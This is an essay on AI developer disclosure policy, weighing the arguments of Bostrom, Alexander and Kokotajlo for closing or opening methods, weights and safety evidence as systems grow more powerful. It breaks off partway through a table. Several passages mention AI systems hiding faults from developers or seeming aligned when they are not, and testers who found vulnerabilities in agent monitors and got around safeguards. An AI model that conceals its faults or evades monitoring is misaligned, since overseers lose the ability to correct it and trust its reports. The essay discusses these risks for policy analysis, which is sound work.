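# Whether AI developers should disclose more about their methods as their systems approach transformative capability

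## What AI developers can disclose, and to whom

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence decide how much to disclose about it, within limits now set by a few laws. Some let anyone download their models. Others sell access to a model but reveal little about how they made it, and the leading companies also run models that nobody outside the company has used. The choice matters more as systems approach transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition by automating scientific research while remaining poor at other things. Because the definition sets no test score as a threshold, two people looking at the same model can disagree about how close it is.

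Supporters of the closing view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom was early to explore in a paper on openness, think developers should share less as their systems become more powerful. They expect publishing details to help hostile or careless people build dangerous systems, and to erode the lead that careful developers could use to work on safety. Supporters of the disclosure view think developers should reveal more as systems become more powerful, because they expect secrecy at that stage to concentrate power in a few companies and leave outsiders unable to oversee them or check their safety claims.

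Both camps talk about "openness", but the word is too broad. Someone can want a company to publish its safety tests but keep its training code secret, or to show the code only to a regulator.

### What there is to disclose

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of its R1 model. A developer cannot undo such a release once other people have copies.

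A developer's methods are the architecture, algorithms, training code, training recipes and training data design it uses to make a model. Its algorithmic secrets are the methods that it knows and its rivals do not. Developers often release a model's weights without its methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable models with downloadable weights, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. IBM went further with its Granite 3.3 model, describing the training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The Stanford researchers therefore distinguish openness, which means that a model's weights are public, from transparency, which means that a company tells the public a good deal about its practices.

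Information about capabilities covers what a system can do and how fast that is changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A falling curve shows outsiders how quickly the underlying models are improving without revealing the company's methods. It doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

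Safety evidence includes tests for dangerous behaviour and records of how safeguards perform. Its most complete form is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies more often publish only parts of this evidence. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed how often its monitoring software had intervened while AI agents worked on the company's systems. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the software blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly one in 47,000. A safety case would need more evidence, starting with an estimate of how many dangerous actions the software missed.

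Developers can also disclose their goals and governance, including what they train their models to do, who decides on a release, and what would make them withhold a model. Google has published the order in which it may widen access to a new model, from internal testing to trusted outside testers to a small share of its users.

The remaining kind of disclosure covers internal use, meaning what a company does with its own models, including unreleased ones. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI now leads.

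### Who learns it, and when

When an AI company publishes something for its customers or critics, its competitors can read it too. Sometimes competitors are the intended readers. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, with each company promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a scheme works better if the companies can see one another's numbers.

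A company can keep sensitive information from rivals through selective access, which means showing it to chosen examiners or regulators without publishing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic this way in the autumn of 2026. It used interviews with staff and internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence that the examiners had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence that it could not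 discuss.

Developers can disclose information to governments without making it public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommends "targeted transparency". Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would give a document on the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies, but not to the general public.

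Developers also differ in when they disclose. They can report before training a model, before their staff start using it, on the day of release, or years later, as OpenAI did with the early part of its loss curve. Some report late or not at all. Stanford HAI notes that Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 well after the model, which drew questions from British lawmakers, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. There can be a good reason for delay, though. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, compares dangerous capabilities to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately. The essay also asks companies to test for such capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to publish their policies for deciding whether to build larger models.

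### Models that exist only inside companies

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release. Stix and colleagues define it slightly more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

The most capable systems appear inside AI companies first, partly because a company has to finish and test a model before selling it, and its employees can use the model in the meantime. Companies also have an incentive to keep such models to themselves. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a model that can do some of their work is very valuable. It helps build the next model, which helps more with the one after that, and the leading company pulls further ahead. Selling access would give competitors some of the benefit. In their April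 2025 Apollo report, Stix and colleagues therefore predicted that companies would keep a growing number of their best systems in-house, some possibly for as long as those systems remained in use.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*. The company sorted them into 372 groups of related results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took computing time equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Outsiders with the training could check the proofs, but they could not give the model a new problem or test it for anything else. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge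 its closed model* (2026) reports researchers' objections to this.

The other sign comes from work that outsiders do not see at all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also covers the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power.

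To produce it, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level, IT之家 reported. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

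The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude, using records that outsiders cannot regrade. METR's separate examination offers some support for the findings. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Public benchmarks could not have shown this because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, they measure what models can do, not how much those models are speeding up AI development inside a company.

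### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measurement of corporate disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on their flagship models.

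Each company can earn up to 100 points, one for each item it discloses well enough. Thirty-four items cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies filed their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, with an AI agent's help in the search. Two team members scored every item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and discussed the rest. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

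The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average score from 58 exaggerates the change in what companies do. The researchers rewrote the test, so 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and several of the others became stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. But companies did become less open in some ways. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used to build its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to file a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

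The counts below, from Wan and colleagues, show how disclosure thins out as the information becomes more useful for checking a company's claims.

| Kind of information | Item | Companies disclosing it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weights themselves | 5 |
| Weights | Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Methods | Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Methods | Code to train and run the model | 1 |
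| Capabilities | Test results at release | 12 |
| Capabilities | Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Capabilities | Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Safety evidence | Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Safety evidence | Measured effect of safeguards | 3 |
| Goals and governance | Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Goals and governance | Organisation chart of the teams involved | 3 |

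The table has no row for internal use because the index hardly covers it. The researchers score models that companies have already released, and no item is about how much of a company's own research is done by AI.

Companies withhold most about four subjects: training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on society. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of training data, such as size and languages, 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for impact. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data and that companies regard computing power as a competitive advantage. They also stress that companies can choose to disclose this information, since IBM earned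 all 34 points. IBM probably had less to lose by doing so than a company at the frontier, since it sells mainly to businesses and put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million.

The scores describe flagship models as of May 2025. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have volunteered the loss curves, and Anthropic has also volunteered its internal measurements. Computing power is still a gap in disclosure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes the chief executives of both companies promising openness. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, said that "the public deserves to know what is going on". She asks AI companies to start by disclosing a number they already have, the amount of computing power used to train each model.

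## The case for closing as AI becomes more powerful

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and its co-chair Sam Altman told an interviewer that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Within a month, the founders had privately agreed that this would have to change. On 2 January 2016, an unnamed correspondent warned Elon Musk, the other co-chair, that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world, and linked to a blog post by Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, replied within an hour.

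The blog post's scenario, as Sutskever summarized it, assumes that AI goes through a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest ability to far more than human ability, and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI has published everything, someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware can skip the safety work and build the unsafe version. Sutskever agreed with this concern and wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

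Sutskever also said that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term, but he did not say how OpenAI would know when to stop. AI researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people.

OpenAI published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed. By then it also had a commercial interest in secrecy. But Sutskever gave his reasons eight years earlier, when OpenAI was a few weeks old and had no product to protect.

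### A careless developer with the same plans

Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes a race between two imaginary developers. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his system until he is confident in it. Dr Amoral wants to finish first, and would win any fair race because skipping years of testing is faster. The hope is that the race won't be fair, because the best researchers will see the danger and join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so under full openness the most careless person with enough hardware determines how soon the AI is launched.

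Alexander thought a sudden jump was plausible because evolution had produced something similar. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that the basic design was the hard part and that the remaining limits were mundane, such as how large a head can fit through a birth canal. Computers have no such limits. If the step from animal-level to superhuman AI mostly means adding hardware, a developer has little time between the first useful system and one that nobody controls. Developers may also learn little about the stronger system from testing the weaker one, because the stronger one has many more ways to cause trouble.

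He granted that openness would be sensible if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. The main worry would then be who owns it, and sharing it widely would be a good answer. AI has improved through a long series of models over the past decade, which looks more like his slow case. But a sudden jump is still possible because AI now does some of the work of improving AI, as Anthropic's measurements of its own research indicate.

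### Why a close race leaves less room for safety

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which he first circulated as a technical report in 2016, makes a more careful argument that does not assume a sudden jump in capability. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable.

Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish their methods, the differences in algorithms largely disappear, leaving mainly computing power and data to separate them. More developers will then be close to the leader when someone builds the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than people.

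A close race matters because developers may be unable to design or install part of an AI's control mechanism until the rest of the system exists. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months after the AI is otherwise fully functional. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months and still be first. If several rivals are only weeks behind, a developer who stops loses the lead to one of them, perhaps the least careful.

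The number of rivals matters as well as their distance, since it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom gives no figures for this, but suppose each rival independently has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to do so. The chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two rivals, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. Real companies influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why a few developers could probably agree to wait more easily than many could.

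Safety can also reduce performance. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so its owner would need roughly a hundred times as much hardware to do the same work in the same time. In a close race, few developers could accept that handicap. A developer with a large lead could accept it for a while, until researchers found a more efficient way to control the system. If none existed, the leader could use its temporary advantage to seek a worldwide agreement against the faster, riskier kind of AI.

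Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expects researchers to share most safety work in any case, so a general move towards openness would mainly speed up everything else, though he thinks this effect is fairly weak. Some safety researchers have applied similar reasoning to their own papers. They argue that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so publishing a general insight mostly helps the people making AI more capable.

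OpenAI's founders answered such worries with the hope that, if many people had AIs, the good ones would hold the bad ones in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because developers who share code and algorithms may build AIs with the same flaw, and those AIs would then fail together. He adds that a balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

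He also worries about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability to more actors. Suppose advanced AI makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the environment, but defending against it remains extremely expensive. Each additional group that could make the organism raises the chance that someone releases it, whether in war, as blackmail or by accident.

Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and they depend partly on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the people now alive die each year. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, and thinks superintelligent AI could greatly extend their lives, has a reason to want it sooner and so to favour openness. The case for closing is stronger for people who give future generations equal weight, because a permanent catastrophe would harm them far more than a delay would.

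### Open early, closed late

This argument allows developers to be open early on. Bostrom points out that if dangerous AI is still far off, anything a developer publishes now will have spread by the time the race reaches its last stage. Publishing it therefore does little to make the race closer at that stage, and it gives people better and cheaper software in the meantime. A project could start open and close at the appropriate time, which is the policy Sutskever had described in his email.

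When developers are unsure whether to publish a method, the case for publishing it weakens as powerful AI approaches. A method published ten years before the final stage of development gives nobody an edge in that stage, but one published six months before might let a dozen developers catch up with the leader. A company also has to start withholding methods before it is sure it should, because it can't take back a method that others have read.

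Bostrom himself raises a serious objection to closing late. People favour openness partly because they hope it will stop a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI to itself. But if a developer can close as soon as its methods become valuable, its earlier openness is not a credible promise to share those benefits. This matters for safety too, because developers have less reason to cut corners if they trust that they will benefit whoever wins, and they won't trust a promise that the winner can withdraw.

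When Altman publicly promised to share whatever OpenAI developed, outsiders had no way of knowing that its founders already expected to narrow that promise. Sutskever's distinction between sharing the science and sharing the benefits only partly answers this problem, since a company can also go back on a promise to share benefits. Bostrom suggests arrangements that would bind developers more firmly without requiring them to publish their methods, such as holding stock in one another and running joint research ventures.

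His case for secrecy is also limited to science and source code. He thinks openness about safety techniques is plainly good as long as it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He is less sure about disclosing capabilities, because telling people how fast AI is advancing helps them prepare but may also spur rivals on. He accepts that outsiders can spot safety problems that insiders miss, a point that supporters of disclosure have emphasized much more.

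### What states and criminals might steal

A developer that publishes nothing can still have its methods stolen. OpenAI's founders were thinking about this by July 2017, according to emails in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed that OpenAI had to change course and outlined a move from nonprofit to a company with its own hardware and then, at an unknown date, to a government project.

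*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why methods are worth stealing. It estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of methods would gain as much as from an eightfold increase in computing power. This would be especially useful to a country that could not buy enough advanced chips. The report cites DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better methods. This example shows how much methods can be worth, but it is not evidence of theft.

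A thief can use stolen weights immediately and remove the model's safeguards. Stolen methods take more work to use, but they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who had taken this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a finished model, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable. They would still have needed chips, data and engineers. A thief without those might sell the technique to someone who had them.

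In 2024 advocates of much tighter security argued that American companies should protect their methods years before they needed to protect their weights to the same standard. They reasoned that the weights of a 2024 model would soon be out of date, but the methods then in development would go into the first transformative systems. They also applied Bostrom's point about pausing to countries, arguing that the United States could spend six months on safety at the critical stage and stay ahead if its lead was a year or two, but not if it was only a month or two.

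The favourite precedent among advocates of closing was atomic physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it could work in a reactor. Leo Szilard, a fellow physicist who feared a German bomb, pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made the same measurement, got a wrong result and concluded that graphite would not work. German scientists had no published American result to check against, and they turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding one number mattered here, but secrecy worked only because Bothe also made a mistake, and the German project had other troubles.

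### How much secrecy is enough

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also treat weights and research ideas as the main secrets of AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare a dangerous model to a recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone can use indefinitely once it is public. They want companies to restrict weights to staff who need them and to guard against employees who might leak them on principle. They also want countries to agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

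Hendrycks and colleagues do not think companies can keep their secrets from a superpower. Closing every route for espionage could take years, and in the meantime it would damage the industry it was supposed to protect. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. A company that removed all these researchers would drive much of its talent abroad and then have to move everyone else to an isolated site. They therefore aim for security that would stop well-funded terrorists and rogue insiders. They consider the public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction a greater danger than theft by a rival state.

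This weakens the 2024 argument. If China can get American methods by spying, secrecy may still keep those methods from terrorists and smaller companies, but it won't give the United States a long lead over China in which to work on safety. The argument about pausing then applies mainly to races between companies that cannot spy as well as states.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want rival states to know more about each other's projects. They expect governments to sabotage any foreign AI project that looks like an attempt to dominate the world, so a state that hides its work risks attack. Inspections would let a state show that a data centre was only running ordinary services. They suggest that an AI could eventually inspect the code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. They would keep research ideas from the public while showing foreign governments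 enough to prevent a war.

In 2026 companies and governments have acted on the closing view without always arguing for it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are one example. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, was secretly trying to slow AI work on encryption. That effort concerns what AI discovers, not how companies train it, but the case for secrecy is similar. Attackers can use a way to break encryption as soon as they learn of it, while everyone else needs time to replace their systems.

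### What would have to be true

The argument about pausing depends on how much safety work has to wait until the most powerful systems exist. If researchers can do nearly all of it in advance on weaker models, a lead at the end is worth much less, and so is the secrecy that protects it. If the crucial work needs the finished system, even a lead of a few months could matter. The argument about theft does not depend on this, since a terrorist with a dangerous model is a problem whether or not anyone wanted to pause.

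Both arguments hold only if methods make a large difference to what other people can build. Bostrom was unsure whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. A recipe for training the largest models is little use to someone who can't afford the chips, so publishing it would mostly help a small number of rich companies and states. Some techniques for improving a model after its initial training are much cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use them to strengthen models whose weights are already public. If the concern is terrorism, the case for secrecy is therefore stronger for a cheap technique that adds a dangerous skill than for a pretraining recipe that only a handful of companies could use. If the concern is a race among those companies, the case for keeping the recipe secret is stronger, because they could use it.

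Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain how to protect methods but take no position on which ones developers should keep secret. They say it is highly contested whether spreading general improvements in AI helps or harms society, and think the answer may change as new capabilities appear. A rule requiring every developer to keep its methods secret above a certain level of capability would not account for differences between methods.

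Someone who favours closing also has to think that losing control of AI, or letting dangerous people have it, is a worse risk than letting a few people control it. Alexander, who made this comparison openly, expected governments to rein in a company that abused its control of AI. He found even the prospect of Google taking over the world less frightening than human extinction, though he would have preferred constitutional government. People who think a company or government could use AI to entrench itself permanently will weigh these risks differently. Hendrycks and colleagues support secrecy, but they also warn that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could build a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow.

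Finally, secrecy helps only if the leading developer is careful and spends its lead on safety instead of on getting further ahead. Alexander's story supports secrecy because Dr Good is the one with something to hide. If a careless company is in front, secrecy protects its lead just as well, and outsiders may not find out that it is careless.

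## The case for disclosing more as AI becomes more powerful

Daniel Kokotajlo used to accept the main argument against openness. He thought it would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. He had worked at OpenAI on governance and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. In April 2025, he explained in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he had changed his mind.

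AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Kokotajlo defines as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. This is a higher bar than transformative AI. His argument has four premises:

1. The leaders of the first project to build AGI will want to hide it, because they will fear a public backlash, rivals who race harder, and opponents who might get the project shut down.
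2. Secrecy will leave a few dozen people to make the system safe and to judge whether they have succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.
3. These people will be biased and in a hurry, so they may trust a system that does not have the goals they think it has.
4. If the system does obey them, the same few people will hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

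If the premises hold, secrecy is dangerous whether the safety work fails or succeeds.

### How a few people could get it wrong

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically tell the public about a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build even more powerful systems. The secret would also be easier to keep, since a company whose AI does the research needs fewer people.

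He gave no data for the estimate, and the delay looks shorter in one later case. Anthropic began widespread internal use of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model in early April, about six weeks later. The capabilities must somewhat predate that internal use, though, because signs of them during training led Anthropic to hold a special safety review before letting staff use the model widely.

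Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House about AGI even if its leaders have bad intentions. If they don't tell the president and an employee speaks out, the government may shut the project down. But a president who is already helping to protect the project from China will probably see the employee as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, since each could leak.

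The group would then face decisions that are hard to make well under pressure. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the team could redesign and retrain the system so that people could monitor its thinking. This would be slow and expensive and produce a less powerful system, and it might not work. Meanwhile, the existing system seems well behaved, and the people who have already approved it have a motive to believe that it is fine.

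Developers can find and fix many faults by watching a system go wrong. Kokotajlo worries most about faults that lead a system to keep developers from noticing them. Even one such fault could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and they have trusted it with wide access. He notes that SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood physics and still lose the rocket, while AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

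He thinks the most likely outcome of a secret project is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned, though he says he is not confident in the argument as a whole. The weaker claim, that a small, hurried group will make more mistakes than a large one with time to check, is much easier to accept.

If the system does obey, its owners could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also expects milder temptations. For example, leaders who would like to give up their power might fear being put on trial for reckless decisions they made earlier, and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

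### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo gives three reasons for disclosing more. He now thinks the race is happening anyway. He used to expect rivals to speed up when a company announced a milestone, but he now believes they will go about as fast as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not, much as the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

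He had also thought about openness too simply, with the release of weights and code at one end and near-total secrecy at the other. He now wants something in between, where the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights.

He also had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough. He used to think the best protection against bad people using AGI to seize power was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt good people to seize power too.

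Disclosure does less harm than he had thought if rivals are already going as fast as they can, and more good if even well-meaning leaders might abuse AGI. Someone could accept the point about abuse of power and still think that disclosure would speed up the race.

### What he wants companies to disclose

Kokotajlo would begin with a promise. The heads of AI companies would state publicly that training AGI in secret, if it turns out to be possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and that they will not do it. Companies would then make commitments, or governments would make rules, that a secret project could not avoid breaking. His examples are:

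- Once its models reach a set score on certain benchmarks, a company publishes its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers can use every model that the company is still using internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for faults and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Its employees can criticise the safety case online without asking permission.

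Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret. Outside researchers would study the model's behaviour by sending requests to computers the company controls, without taking a copy. His proposals do not require companies to publish their methods, although a convincing safety case might have to describe some of them. Publishing methods in full is a separate and more radical proposal.

He estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking safety cases and studying the models. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics. He accepts that hostile people would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback. He argues that China's spies will probably know most of it already, and that a safety case does little to help anyone build a model faster.

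A commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expected the measures to speed up rivals a great deal. Internal results, model access and employees talking openly would show rivals which research was working and help them raise money. Rivals could also train their own models on the outputs. The commenter also asked how companies would stop 10,000 researchers from misusing the models. Replies suggested monitoring use automatically, limiting each researcher to a modest amount, and having people audit about one conversation in a thousand. This seems workable for misuse, but it would not stop a researcher from telling a competitor what the model could do.

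Kokotajlo had already proposed a more modest version with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI. The two disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. But they agreed on four measures, which they published the next month in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

- A company tells the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It reveals that the capability exists but not how it was achieved, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
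- A company publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow, so that users can tell intended behaviour from a fault.
- A company publishes its safety cases, with sensitive parts removed, so that scientists and the public can comment. No regulator has to approve them.
- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

Ball and Kokotajlo pointed out that the leading AI companies all say they want democratic decisions about AI. They argued that this is impossible if the public, and even many experts, do not know what the companies are building. They also expected this ignorance to lead to bad laws as easily as to no laws.

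Parts of the list have since become law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some whistleblowers and requires companies to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the summaries are confidential and the law provides no independent way to verify them. Neither the whistleblower protections nor the summaries give the public the regular updates on new capabilities that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted.

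### Why outsiders may help safety more than capability

Outside experts cannot make a secret system safer. Bostrom notes that they cannot make it more capable either, so at first glance openness might speed up both safety and capability work. Supporters of disclosure need a reason to think it would help safety more.

Bostrom suggests an argument based on self-deception. A developer that wrongly thinks its model can write working software finds out when the software fails, but one that wrongly thinks its model is safe may see no sign of the mistake until something goes badly wrong. Optimism can therefore distort beliefs about safety more than beliefs about capability, and outsiders who do not share that optimism can correct more errors about safety. Bostrom compares this to the dispute over whether to continue experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, which has involved the researchers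 doing the experiments and epidemiologists in a neighbouring field.

Outsiders may also put a larger share of their effort into safety than a developer does, because everyone benefits from safety work while the developer gets much of the profit from a more capable model. But if a developer is unusually conscientious, openness could have the opposite effect by letting in people who care less about safety than its own staff do. Bostrom adds that most groups will regard themselves as unusually conscientious whether they are or not, which makes this argument a convenient excuse for secrecy.

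His argument identifies the direction of the effect but not its size. Thousands of outsiders with access to a model, some of whom would work for competitors, might find a few safety problems and many ways to make the model more useful. Whether disclosure helps safety more than capability depends on what the developer discloses. Test results and records of safeguards mostly help people who want to check safety, whereas training code helps anyone who wants to build a model.

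Recent cases support the claim that insiders miss things. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. All of these testers had privileged access, though, so their success shows that outside scrutiny is valuable, but not that the public needs to see the same material.

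Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview bears more directly on self-deception. The company reviewed an early version for 24 hours before widespread internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and rely too heavily on monitoring its written reasoning. It said it was not confident it had found every such problem.

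Insiders caught and published these errors, which counts against the idea that a company will always fool itself. But Anthropic also reported that the model had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and its own staff's impressions. Bostrom had assumed that capability, at least, would be easy to measure. If it is becoming harder to measure, developers need outside views on both questions.

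### Why higher stakes are not enough

The arguments so far could justify disclosure at any level of capability. The disclosure view also claims that developers should reveal *more* as their systems become more powerful. Its supporters often argue that a mistake with a stronger model could do far more damage, so outside checks are more valuable. But a hostile or careless person could also do more damage with information disclosed about a stronger model.

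Suppose that publishing a document lowers the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, because outsiders find a fault, and raises it by 3 points, because the document also helps reckless rivals and attackers. The expected benefit or harm of each effect is the disaster's severity, in arbitrary units, multiplied by the change in its probability.

| Invented figures | Weak system | Powerful system, same chances | Powerful system, different chances |
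|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a disaster | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
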